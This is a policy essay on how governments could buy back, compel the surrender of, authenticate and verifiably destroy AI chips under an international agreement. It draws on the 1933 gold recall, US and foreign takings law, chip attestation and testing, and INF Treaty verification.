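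A common buyback price would stop owners from moving chips between participating countries to get a better offer. It wouldn't stop them from selling to buyers outside the agreement. Even inside the agreement, a common price of $17,000 would fail if Chinese companies could still pay $50,000 on the black market, so the participating governments would all have to ban unmonitored use and enforce the ban.

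A production limit would make it harder to manufacture chips just to sell them back, or to replace chips that have been surrendered, but it would also make the remaining chips scarcer. In China, a crackdown on smuggling helped nearly double server prices within months, and a worldwide limit could likewise make hiding and smuggling chips more profitable. If governments publish a buyback price while they are still negotiating a limit, factories and their customers can add to the stock of chips before the limit takes effect. Governments should therefore agree on the limit and a cut-off date in the past before they publish the price.

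## Can governments compel owners to hand over chips, and what must they pay?

Owners can refuse even a well-designed buyback, so a government that wants nearly every chip has to order owners to hand them over and then work out what it owes them. The United States did this with gold in 1933. Gold was valuable, easy to hide and held by both banks and private citizens.

### The gold recall of 1933

In early 1933 the dollar was tied to gold at $20.67 an ounce. As banks failed, people withdrew gold and hoarded it, which drained the reserves behind the currency. On 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which amended a wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, so that the president could also ban gold hoarding in a peacetime emergency. A separate section let the Treasury Secretary demand people's gold, and anyone who refused faced a penalty of twice its value.

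President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 6102 on 5 April. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933) reproduces the text. Owners had until 1 May to take their gold coins, bars and gold certificates (banknotes that the Treasury had promised to redeem in gold) to a bank in the Federal Reserve system. The order exempted:

- gold that industries, professions and artists needed for their normal work
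- up to $100 per person in coins and certificates, equal to just under five ounces, and rare coins of interest to collectors
- gold held for foreign governments and central banks
- gold licensed for other purposes, such as re-export.

Banks paid for the gold in ordinary money at the old price of $20.67 an ounce. The Treasury covered transport and insurance and could allow more time in cases of hardship. Anyone who wilfully broke the order risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

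In August Roosevelt replaced the order with one that made holders report their gold under oath and barred anyone from acquiring more without a licence. A Treasury order in December removed most of the exemptions and led to a final deadline of 17 January 1934. By then the market price was about $33 an ounce. Two weeks later, under the Gold Reserve Act, the government revalued gold at $35. People who had surrendered their gold as ordered had received 41 percent less than the new price.

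### How much gold came in?

This table shows the gold coins and certificates held outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve banks, according to official figures from the time.

| | End of February 1933 | End of January 1934 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coins | $571 million | $287 million | 50% |
| Gold certificates | $649 million | $178 million | 73% |
| Total | $1,220 million | $465 million | 62% |

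Most of the coins that people turned in arrived before Roosevelt signed the order. Holdings had fallen to $367 million by the end of March, and they fell by only $32 million more in April. Time's *Gold Indictment No. 1* reports that people turned in more than a third of the gold in circulation within 30 days of the March law. The threat of penalties and the reopening of sound banks had probably persuaded most of those who were willing to comply.

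Officials assumed that most of the missing $287 million in coins had been lost, exported or put in collections. Economic historians later estimated that people had lost at most $13 million in coins since 1907 and taken about $80 million abroad without a record. They also found that owners handed in less than $12 million between 1934 and 1960. That leaves over $180 million, nearly a third of the coins outstanding before the recall, which people apparently kept illegally.

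Owners surrendered gold certificates at a higher rate than gold coins, perhaps because the coins still contained gold after the Treasury stopped redeeming certificates. A hidden chip is more like a coin, since it keeps working even when the law requires its surrender.

### Few prosecutions

The first person charged was Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer who had left 27 gold bars, worth about $135,000, with Chase National Bank. He sued when the bank refused to return them, and prosecutors then charged him with failing to report his gold and failing to deliver it. In *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (1933), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York upheld the reporting charge but dismissed the delivery charge, because the president had issued the order and Congress had given the power to demand gold to the Treasury Secretary. The government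 eventually took Campbell's gold anyway. The Treasury Secretary issued the December order himself, which corrected the mistake.

Other known cases involved smaller sums. Secret Service agents arrested 14 people in four cities after a sting operation and seized $24,000 in gold. A Californian received six months in prison and a $500 fine for possessing 78 ounces. These amounts were small compared with the $180 million or more still missing, so the cases could have had little effect except as a warning.

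### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the gold policy in February 1935, by five votes to four. In *Nortz v. United States* (1935), the plaintiff had surrendered gold certificates for $106,300 and received the same amount in paper money. He said the gold was worth $170,634 and sued for the difference.

The Court awarded him nothing because he had lost nothing by not receiving gold coins. If the Treasury had paid him in gold, he would have had to return the coins immediately for the same number of paper dollars, and he couldn't lawfully have sold them at home or abroad. The judges therefore didn't decide whether the recall had taken his property.

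His lawyers had anticipated this reasoning. They asked whether the government, which had commandeered the entire output of some factories during the First World War, could have set its own price on the grounds that nobody else was allowed to buy. The government replied that gold certificates were money, and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate the value of money.

In *Perry v. United States* (1935), a bondholder sued over a government bond that promised repayment in gold coin of the old weight. Congress had cancelled such promises in June 1933. He wanted $1.69 in new money for each dollar of the bond, matching the rise in the gold price. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Congress had acted unconstitutionally in breaking the government's own promise, but awarded him nothing because he could legally have used the gold only as money and hadn't shown that his dollars bought less than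 before.

Both rulings valued property only for the uses the government still permitted. A government could apply the same reasoning to chips by banning their use and then offering almost nothing for them. But the Court relied heavily on the special legal status of money, so the gold cases give only weak support for doing this to chips.

### When does a ban become a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Scher and colleagues name this rule, the Takings Clause, as a possible route for bringing American chips into monitored facilities. Whether it requires payment depends largely on whether the government takes the chips or only restricts what owners may do with them.

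The clearest modern case on taking goods is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support raisin prices, federal rules had required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. The Supreme Court held that personal property has the same protection against seizure as land, and that the requirement was a taking even though growers kept a right to share in any profit from later sales. Under this ruling, an order to hand over chips would almost certainly require payment, even if owners kept some financial interest in them.

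A government that restricts how owners use their property, rather than taking it, may not have to pay them. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders owned objects made with eagle feathers that they had acquired legally before Congress banned their sale. The traders could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them, and the Court required no compensation. Some justices later wanted to limit the decision to its facts, but the Court has never overruled it, and *Horne* relied on the same distinction between restricting goods and seizing them. A law that banned large training runs but let owners use their chips for other work would probably not require payment either.

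Banning possession falls between these cases. In December 2018 the federal government reclassified bump stocks as machine guns. These devices let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected owners' claims for compensation. It reasoned that Congress had banned private ownership of new machine guns long before, so buyers had taken the risk that officials would apply the ban to bump stocks.

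That reasoning lost its basis in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks were not machine guns and the agency had no power to ban them. It would have applied poorly to chips anyway, since no older law forbids people to own AI accelerators.

A government could rely on older cases instead. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without compensating brewers, and in 1928 it let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees, without paying for them, to protect nearby apple orchards. In 1992 the Court said that owners of commercial goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless. A ban that Congress passed to prevent a catastrophe might therefore survive without compensation. But the brewers kept their buildings, while a chip that nobody may own has no remaining use. The question is unsettled, and losing in court could be expensive, since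 the chips of the five largest American owners are worth about $400 billion at replacement cost.

Scher and colleagues' plan would avoid much of this dispute, because owners would keep legal title. Large data centres would stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters would move their chips and then use them remotely. Owners could still claim for moving costs and lost business, but would have to prove the loss. In 1926 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a small railway's claim for $14,426 over federal control of its line, because the company had no evidence of any loss.

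Inspections might cause more legal difficulty. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. It made an exception for reasonable safety inspections attached to a licence. A law that licensed large data centres and made inspection a condition of the licence would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that only gave inspectors a right to enter.

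### Could a president act under existing law?

No current federal statute clearly lets a president requisition privately owned AI chips in peacetime. Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 came closest. It allowed the government to requisition equipment and materials for national defence, with payment, but Congress let it lapse in 1953 and repealed it in 2009. In 1977, Congress also limited the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the law behind the gold recall, to wartime.

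| Power | What it allows | Why it falls short for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first, and stopping people from hoarding scarce materials | It is meant to get goods into use, and Congress has to keep renewing most of it |
| Selective Service law | Taking over factories that refuse defence orders | It covers production, not chips already sold |
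| Shipping law | Requisitioning ships in a national emergency | It covers only vessels |
| Communications Act | Controlling communications facilities in war or under threat of war | No court has decided whether an AI data centre counts |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freezing property in which a foreigner has an interest | It doesn't reach purely American-owned chips, and confiscation requires an attack or armed hostilities |

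A president who acted without a statute would probably lose in court. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Even a valid law can fail if the wrong official uses it, as in Campbell's case. A chip programme would therefore need a new act specifying who may issue the order, which chips it covers and how owners can challenge the price. Scher and colleagues cite two laws that Congress passed to make companies comply with treaties, one on chemical weapons and one on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

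### The date that sets the price

When the US government takes property, courts normally award what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. The choice of day could change the payment for a chip from thousands of dollars to almost nothing. Take an H100 that cost $25,000 in 2024 and would sell second-hand for about $11,000 in 2026:

| Basis for payment | Amount |
|---|---|
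| Market price just before the government announces a ban | $11,000 |
| Market price after the announcement, if buyers see a 50% chance of a ban | $5,500 |
| Market price once nobody may buy or use the chip | Scrap value |
| Three years' lost rent, falling by a third each year | $49,000 before costs |

The second row assumes that a ban would make the chip worthless. If buyers think a ban has probability q, they will pay at most (1 − q) × $11,000. When q is 80 percent, that is $2,200.

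In land cases, courts usually ignore price changes that the government's project has caused. Otherwise a government could announce a reservoir, wait for land prices in the valley to collapse, and buy cheaply. A chip owner would argue that the ban and the surrender order are one project, and ask for $11,000.

Besides the gold cases, the government could cite a 1950 Supreme Court ruling about black pepper. The army had requisitioned a trader's pepper in 1944, when wartime controls limited its price to about 6.6 cents a pound. The trader wanted 22 cents, partly because it could have stored the pepper and sold it after the war, but the Court held that the controlled price was enough. However, other traders could still legally sell pepper at that price, whereas a total ban on chips would leave them with no legal price. If a court decided that chip owners were due compensation, it would probably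 use the price before the ban was announced.

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by specifying in the law that chips be valued as of a date before the announcement. Owners would then gain nothing from rushing to sell, and the government couldn't profit from a price drop caused by its own threat. Courts would still have the final say on whether the payment was just.

Lost rent is a poor basis for compensating owners when the government takes their chips permanently. American courts rarely award lost business profits, and a chip's market price already reflects what a buyer expects to earn from it.

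Rent matters more if the government takes chips temporarily, because courts then usually award their rental value. Storing an H100 for three years could therefore cost the government more than buying it, even after subtracting the owner's running costs from the rent, and the chip would be out of date when returned. A government considering storage because it seems less drastic than destruction should estimate this cost first.

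### Rules in other countries

Australia's constitution lets the federal parliament acquire property only on "just terms", but the High Court has interpreted "acquire" narrowly. When tobacco companies challenged a law that removed their logos from cigarette packets, the court ruled in 2012 that the government owed them nothing because it had gained no property from their loss. An order to surrender chips to the federal government would therefore require just terms, while a ban that left owners to scrap their own chips might not. The rule doesn't apply to the states, but owners of banned guns were still paid in the 1996 buyback.

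The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions but allows governments to take them in the public interest. The European Court of Human Rights looks for a fair balance between the owner and the public. For a taking, it normally expects payment reasonably related to the property's value, but it has accepted less than full market value for major social reforms. It treats a ban as control of use, for which payment is only one factor. After Britain banned handguns in 1997 and paid for the guns, the court rejected a distributor's claim for lost future business. A European cloud company's claim for years of lost rent would probably fail too.

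China's constitution allows the state to expropriate property permanently or requisition it for temporary use, in the public interest and with compensation. The Civil Code lets authorities requisition movable goods in emergencies, but they must return the goods afterwards and pay for any loss or damage. The Code's detailed rules on expropriation cover land and buildings, so a programme to destroy chips would probably need a new law, which China's legislature could pass quickly. Owners would have trouble challenging the price because Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

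Foreign companies may also have a remedy under investment treaties, thousands of which let a company bring a claim against a foreign government before an international tribunal. Most of these treaties require prompt payment at market value for expropriated investments. Many, including those based on the American model, also exclude any change in value caused by advance knowledge of the expropriation. For an H100, that would normally mean paying $11,000 rather than $5,500.

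These treaties also usually leave some room for bans. Under the American model treaty, fair, non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare count as expropriation only in rare cases. The United States and China, the most important pair of countries, have no investment treaty with each other, so they would have to settle the matter in the chip agreement itself. Countries with such treaties could agree to suspend claims over chips, but ending a treaty often leaves existing investments protected for another ten or twenty years.

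### Chips abroad, tenants and lenders

The gold recall applied to gold in the continental United States, including foreign-owned gold. A Swiss company that had left $1.25 million in coins with an American firm received paper money for them. A recall would probably also apply to chips by location, because only the country where a chip is located can easily send officials to collect it. A foreign company whose chips were in the United States would usually be entitled to compensation, as the Supreme Court held in 1931 for a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned.

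American companies also own large numbers of chips in other countries. Washington could order a company to shut down its chips in a Gulf data centre or bring them home, since it has power over the company. But the host government could forbid their removal or seize them for its own use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes each country responsible for the clusters in its own jurisdiction. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the coalition's technical body, and both countries would have to cooperate on an international transfer. This would work between members, but a host outside the agreement could keep the chips, and the American owner might then ask its own government for compensation as well.

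Companies that rent chips have a weaker claim to compensation than owners. In the gold cases, the government argued that frustrating a contract is different from taking property, and it cited a 1923 ruling. In that case, the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a customer with a valuable contract to buy some of it received nothing. By the same reasoning, AI companies that rent their chips would probably have no claim of their own after a recall. Congress could choose to pay them too, but it would have to avoid paying twice for the same income.

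Lenders whose loans are secured by chips have better protection, because a claim on particular property counts as property itself. Some cloud companies have borrowed billions of dollars this way. In 1960 the Supreme Court ordered the government to compensate suppliers who had a legal claim on unfinished navy boats, after the government took the boats and made that claim worthless.

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 H100s and owes $15 million secured on them:

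| Payment per chip | Total | Lender receives | Owner receives | Debt left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 (replacement) | $17 million | $15 million | $2 million | None |
| $11,000 (before announcement) | $11 million | $11 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| $5,500 (after announcement) | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | Nothing | $9.5 million |

In the last two cases the company loses its chips, receives no money and still owes millions. It may go bankrupt even though the government has paid a defensible market price. Such a company has a strong reason to delay, and its lender may press it to sell the chips abroad before the deadline. Paying indebted owners the replacement cost would reduce this pressure, but it would also reward the companies that borrowed most. Government loans to cover the shortfall would probably be a better use of the money.

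### Objections and replies

The gold recall shows how strongly people can object even when they are paid. McReynolds, writing for the four dissenting judges in the gold cases, predicted "confiscation of property rights and repudiation of national obligations". Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program* quotes a critic from 1934 who called the policy "completely immoral". Others said it frightened businesses and delayed recovery. According to the same essay, economic historians have since concluded that the policy helped to end the Depression, including Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, otherwise harsh critics of the Federal Reserve.

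That defends the expansion of the money supply, but not the treatment of people who handed in their gold. They would have received about $520 million more at $35 an ounce. Someone who hid coins and sold them abroad did far better than someone who obeyed in April. If a chip programme repeated this, owners would learn to hold out the next time, so governments have a practical as well as a moral reason to pay a fair price.

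One could also object that owners deserve less. The largest are among the richest companies in the world, and if their chips endanger everyone, taxpayers shouldn't have to buy them out. This argument is stronger for a company that kept buying chips after the government warned it than for a university that bought some for medical research. A levy on the AI industry could cover the cost without leaving small owners unpaid, much as Australia funded its gun buyback by raising income tax.

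The objection about state power is harder to answer. Roosevelt used a law written for a world war to deal with a banking crisis, and Americans could not freely own gold again until the end of 1974. A chip law could also outlast its purpose, and governments could use it to decide who may have powerful computers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but this relies on their guess that perhaps one to ten people would control the result. They propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

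The gold recall stayed in force for about forty years, which suggests that Congress should also put an expiry date in a chip recall law, so that the government has to justify extending it.

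## How can a collector tell that a surrendered chip is genuine?

Officials should pay only for genuine chips. Some sellers will offer junk. Others will try to keep a working chip while officials record it as destroyed, which is more dangerous because inspectors then stop looking for it. A collector therefore has to establish what type of chip each surrendered object is and which individual unit it is.

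### Frauds that have already happened

Forgers already make convincing fake gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* describes a used card from eBay that didn't work. Someone had ground the markings off its processor and memory chips and engraved the part numbers found on a genuine card. The first clear sign of fraud was an odd-looking solder pad, which the repairer saw only under a microscope.

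Other forgers pass off a weaker chip as a stronger one. The RTX 3080 Ti's processor fits the same connections as the RTX 4090's, and Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* reports that after relabelling, only the position of a tiny resistor distinguished it from a real RTX 4090 processor. Forgers did this for cards worth about $2,000, so a buyback price of $17,000 would justify better fakes.

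Some sellers leave the processor out of a graphics card. In Tom's Hardware's *Hong Kong RTX 4090 buyer shocked as purchase lacked GPU and VRAM*, a buyer met the seller in person, and the card's decorative lights came on when he installed it. A repairer then found that the processor and several memory chips were missing. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* mentions a fraud committed after a sale, in which a buyer took the processor and memory out of a working card and returned the rest to the seller. An owner could similarly cheat a buyback by swapping a chip after it had passed inspection.

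The case closest to what a chip programme would face involves whole servers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting Super Micro servers to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, claimed to be the final user and secretly sent large numbers to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. Before a US Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas.

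That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant.

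An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have accepted the dummies, but switching a few of them on would have exposed the fraud.

False labels can also disguise real chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a separate case, in which prosecutors accused a New York man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". Someone could use the same method to keep chips off a register.

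### Serial numbers

The cheapest check is to read a chip's serial number and look it up in two lists. The maker's list should give the model, the date of manufacture and the first buyer. The programme's list contains every chip already handed in. If all collection sites share the second list, collectors will catch anyone who tries to get paid twice under the same number.

If the number on a surrendered chip matches the maker's records, that shows only that the maker once built a chip with that number. An owner could copy a real chip's number onto a fake, surrender the fake and keep the real chip, which the official list would then show as destroyed. A working chip can also report its identity electronically. That identity is harder to change than a sticker, so the collector should compare it with the number on the sticker whenever the chip runs.

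### Attestation

Attestation is a stronger check, because the chip proves its identity with a secret key that Nvidia sets permanently in the hardware. The chip uses the key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but nobody can produce one without the secret key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains the process, which a collector could use as follows:

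1. The collector's computer obtains a chain of five certificates, which link the chip's own key to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. It checks the signatures against its own copy of the root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. It sends the chip a new random number, known as a challenge. The chip returns a signed report that includes the number, so a recording of an earlier answer won't work.
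4. It compares the report's measurements of the chip's internal software with values that Nvidia has approved.

Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, were the first GPUs to support attestation, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for the newer Blackwell chips. Gaming cards and older GPUs such as the A100 do not support it. Hopper and Blackwell chips made up about 60 percent of the computing power sold by all makers by September 2025, so attestation could cover more than half of the world's stock.

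A valid answer to the challenge shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but that chip might be somewhere else, because a fake could pass the challenge on to a real chip and return its answer. The collector should therefore move the surrendered chip to a trusted server with no outside connection, and check for revoked certificates on another computer.

Someone might also extract a chip's secret key and put it in a fake, which could then pass as that chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A shared list of chip identities would expose the fraud if the same identity came up twice.

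Attestation can also reject genuine chips. Nvidia warns that some Hopper chips fail under older driver software because a repair permanently switched off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements in step 4. A collector should update the software and try again before accusing anyone of fraud. A certificate that doesn't lead back to Nvidia is much stronger evidence of fraud than a wrong measurement, especially when the chip is about to be destroyed.

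### Timed tests

A collector can also give the chip a calculation that a weaker one couldn't finish in time. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. With 16,384 rows, that is 8.8 trillion operations:

| Chip | Shortest possible time at rated 16-bit speed |
|---|---|
| H100 | 9 milliseconds |
| A100 | 28 milliseconds |
| RTX 4090 | 53 milliseconds |

With a limit of 20 milliseconds, an H100 running at half its rated speed would pass and an A100 running perfectly would fail. The collector should use new random tables each time so that nobody can store the answers in advance.

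The collector also has to check that the answer is right, but this doesn't require another H100. Suppose the chip returns C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The collector picks a random column of numbers r and works out A × (B × r) and C × r, which should agree apart from rounding. This takes about 6n² operations, over 5,000 times fewer than the original task, so a laptop can do it in about a second. A wrong answer could pass by luck, but this becomes very unlikely after the check is repeated with a few different random columns.

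Speed alone doesn't identify every model. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so the collector should also fill the memory with random numbers and read them back. Together, these tests would catch dummies, empty boards and weaker chips with false labels, but they wouldn't detect a chip that has already passed under another number.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a timing test that might show whether a chip is genuine without the maker's key. A GPU has many processing blocks, and some take slightly longer than others to fetch data from a given part of memory. The test turns these delays into a map of the chip. During six hours of heavy use, the delays on an RTX 5090 typically varied by only 0.09 of a clock cycle. The maps also differ between generations: an H200 shows two groups of 66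 blocks, a B200 shows two groups of 74, and the older V100 shows no such groups.

The test distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. These cards share a processor design but have different numbers of working blocks, so the result doesn't show that the test could tell two H100s apart. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim. The test also needs a previous map of the same chip for comparison. It would be most useful against swaps, since a collector could map a chip on arrival and again just before its destruction. A full map of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds.

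### Chips that no longer work

A dead chip can't answer a challenge or run a calculation, so the collector has to examine it physically. An X-ray can show whether the processor and memory are present and whether their layout matches a genuine chip's. A microscope can reveal grinding, new engraving and poor soldering. Neither test proves that the chip ever worked. A factory reject may look identical to a chip that failed after years of use, and the collector can tell them apart only from sales records.

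A laboratory could also open the chip and photograph its circuits. This ruins the chip, so buyers who want to use their chips can't test many this way, but a buyback will destroy the hardware anyway. The main constraint is the laboratory's time, so it would make sense to open only a small sample.

This table gives rough costs, assuming that staff time costs $60 an hour and that a $300,000 X-ray machine examines 100,000 boards before it wears out:

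| Check | What it establishes | Cost per chip | Dead chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The maker built a chip with this number, and no one has handed it in before | Under $1 | Yes |
| Attestation and timed tests | The chip's identity, speed and memory | $15 for 15 minutes | No |
| X-ray and microscope | The right parts are present | $8 to $10 | Yes |
| Opening the chip | The circuits have the right design | Probably hundreds of dollars | Yes |

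Scher and colleagues propose paying a reduced price for broken chips, so a forger could claim that a fake is a real chip that no longer runs. A programme could pay for a broken chip only if its number is on the maker's list and its owner can show how they got it. It could also compare the share of broken chips in each batch with the usual rate. If 5 percent of chips are normally broken, a batch of 1,000 should contain about 50, and would rarely contain more than 65 by chance. A batch with 80 should be checked more closely, though the cause could be innocent, such as a single cooling failure in a data centre.

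### Would a rival state trust Nvidia's records?

Attestation depends on trust in Nvidia. Nvidia (2025) says that the separate security chips in its systems have certificates that lead back to its root certificate, and that it supports no others. Whoever controls the root key could certify a chip that Nvidia never made. China might fear that the US government would order Nvidia to certify dummies, so that American companies could shred the dummies and keep their real chips.

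American inspectors would have less to worry about when a Chinese company handed in Nvidia chips, because Nvidia would have little reason to help the company cheat and could be prosecuted in the United States if it did. The same certificate could therefore be good evidence for the American government but poor evidence for the Chinese government.

For working chips, the timed tests can replace much of this trust. If a device performs hundreds of trillions of operations a second and has 80 GB of fast memory, destroying it removes an AI chip, whoever made it. Chinese and American inspectors could each use their own servers to test chips surrendered in the other country. This would put few of the owners' secrets at risk, because a chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

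The tests can't show how many chips a country originally had. For that, inspectors could compare Nvidia's sales records with those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes its processors, and of the companies that supply the memory. China might object that most of these companies are in countries friendly to the United States, but its own customs records would provide a partial check. Nvidia could also publish a cryptographic hash of its full list of chips, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. The hash would expose later additions without revealing who bought what. Nvidia should publish it before negotiations begin, when it would have little reason to invent entries.

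Other makers' chips raise the same problem in different forms:

- **Google's TPUs.** Google designs these chips and owns most of them, so its records come from the company under inspection. The same is true of Amazon's Trainium chips. Together the two makers had sold about a quarter of the world's AI computing power by September 2025. Timed tests would work if Google supplied a suitable server and software, but inspectors would need to examine that equipment too.
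- **Huawei's chips.** Most are in China, and any proof of identity would rest on keys and records that Huawei controls. The United States would be no more willing to trust these than China would be to trust Nvidia's. Inspectors would depend mainly on timed tests and physical examination, with genuine samples for comparison.
- **Older GPUs.** Serial numbers and timed tests would have to suffice for A100s and earlier models. This is a small gap, because A100s and A800s provide only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power.

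Inspection costs are unlikely to prevent an agreement. Baker roughly estimated that the direct costs of inspecting chips in data centres would be similar to or lower than those that states had accepted for nuclear inspections. Inspectors checking chips before destruction would need to test each one only once or twice, whereas those in data centres would have to keep returning.

### How many chips should inspectors test?

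Inspectors don't need to test every chip to detect large-scale cheating. Suppose a share p of a very large batch is fake, and inspectors choose n chips at random:

- The chance that one check misses the fakes is 1 − p.
- The chance that all n checks miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ.
- The chance of finding at least one fake is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraction p of the surrendered chips are fake, inspectors need to test at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) randomly chosen chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. This is about 3 ÷ p when p is small.

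| Share of fakes | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. In a batch of 1,000 chips with 10 fakes, inspectors need about 258 checks instead of 299, because they never test the same chip twice. If the test misses half of the fakes, they need about 598 checks in a large batch. A thorough test on a small sample may therefore be better than a quick look at a larger one.

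In an agreement between states, the share of fakes that inspectors need to detect depends on how many hidden chips would be dangerous. If a country surrenders a million H100s and 2,000 are fake, the share of fakes, p, is 0.2 percent, and inspectors who check 1,497 chips have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If the world surrendered 20 million chips and 2,000 were fake, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. Doing every test short of opening the chip costs $25 per chip, so testing 30,000 would cost $750,000.

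Finding a fake gives inspectors a reason to test the rest of the batch and search for the missing hardware, although it doesn't recover the hidden chip. A state that fears being caught may decide not to cheat. Sampling works only if inspectors choose the chips themselves after the owner has presented the whole batch, because an owner who knew the sample in advance could put genuine chips in it.

Sampling is less suitable when a government pays for each chip. If 1 percent of a million chips are fake, paying $17,000 for each fake wastes $170 million, while testing every chip costs $25 million. Testing them all saves money if more than about one chip in 680 is fake, assuming the tests catch every fake. Testing 20 million chips would cost $500 million, about 0.15 percent of the $340 billion price of the chips.

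Heavy penalties can reduce the number of tests. Suppose the government pays P for a chip, a fake costs c to make, and a seller caught with one pays a fine F. If officials test a share s of all chips, the expected profit from a fake is:

(1 − s) × P − s × F − c

Cheating loses money on average when s, the share of chips tested, is greater than (P − c) ÷ (P + F), where P is the price paid per chip, c is the cost of a fake and F is the fine. With a price of $17,000 and a fake that costs $500, officials would have to test 97 percent of chips if the only penalty were refusal to pay. A $50,000 fine would lower this to 25 percent. But officials can't fine a seller they can't identify, so a programme that lets sellers stay anonymous should test every chip before paying.

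## How can one side prove to another that chips were destroyed?

Somebody could remove a chip after it has passed every test but before it is shredded. A rival government therefore needs evidence that the chip inspectors tested is the one that went into the shredder, and that nobody can use the remains. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and their procedures are detailed enough to adapt.

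### How the INF Treaty worked

The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It came into force in June 1988 and gave both sides three years to destroy them. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes several kinds of check:

- **Data exchange.** Each government told the other the number, location and technical characteristics of everything the treaty covered, and updated the figures every six months.
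- **Baseline inspections.** In 1988 inspectors visited the declared sites to confirm the figures.
- **Elimination inspections.** Inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles.
- **Close-out inspections.** They visited bases and factories where missile work had ended.
- **Short-notice inspections.** For ten years after the destruction, each side could still make a limited number of visits to current and former missile sites.
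- **Factory monitoring.** Each side could post inspectors at the gates of one of the other's plants for up to 13 years.

For a baseline inspection, the inspectors named the site 4 to 48 hours after they were due to land, and the hosts had to get them there within nine hours. According to the inspection protocol, the inspectors could guard the exits, and no vehicle big enough to carry a missile could leave until they had checked it.

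A second protocol, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, prescribed a method for each item. For the SS-20, the main Soviet missile, crews could burn the rocket stages or blow up the whole missile in its launch canister. They also had to crush the nose section, cut the launching mechanism in two and saw at least 78 centimetres off the back of the launch vehicle. The cuts had to avoid the assembly joints so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. Crews had to destroy training missiles as well.

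An inspector recorded the type and number of items immediately before each elimination. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, describes leading an American team to the Kapustin Yar test site, where both ends of the canister were open so the team could measure the missile inside and check that it was an SS-20. Inspectors watched burning stages continuously until the fire was out, and then both sides signed a written confirmation.

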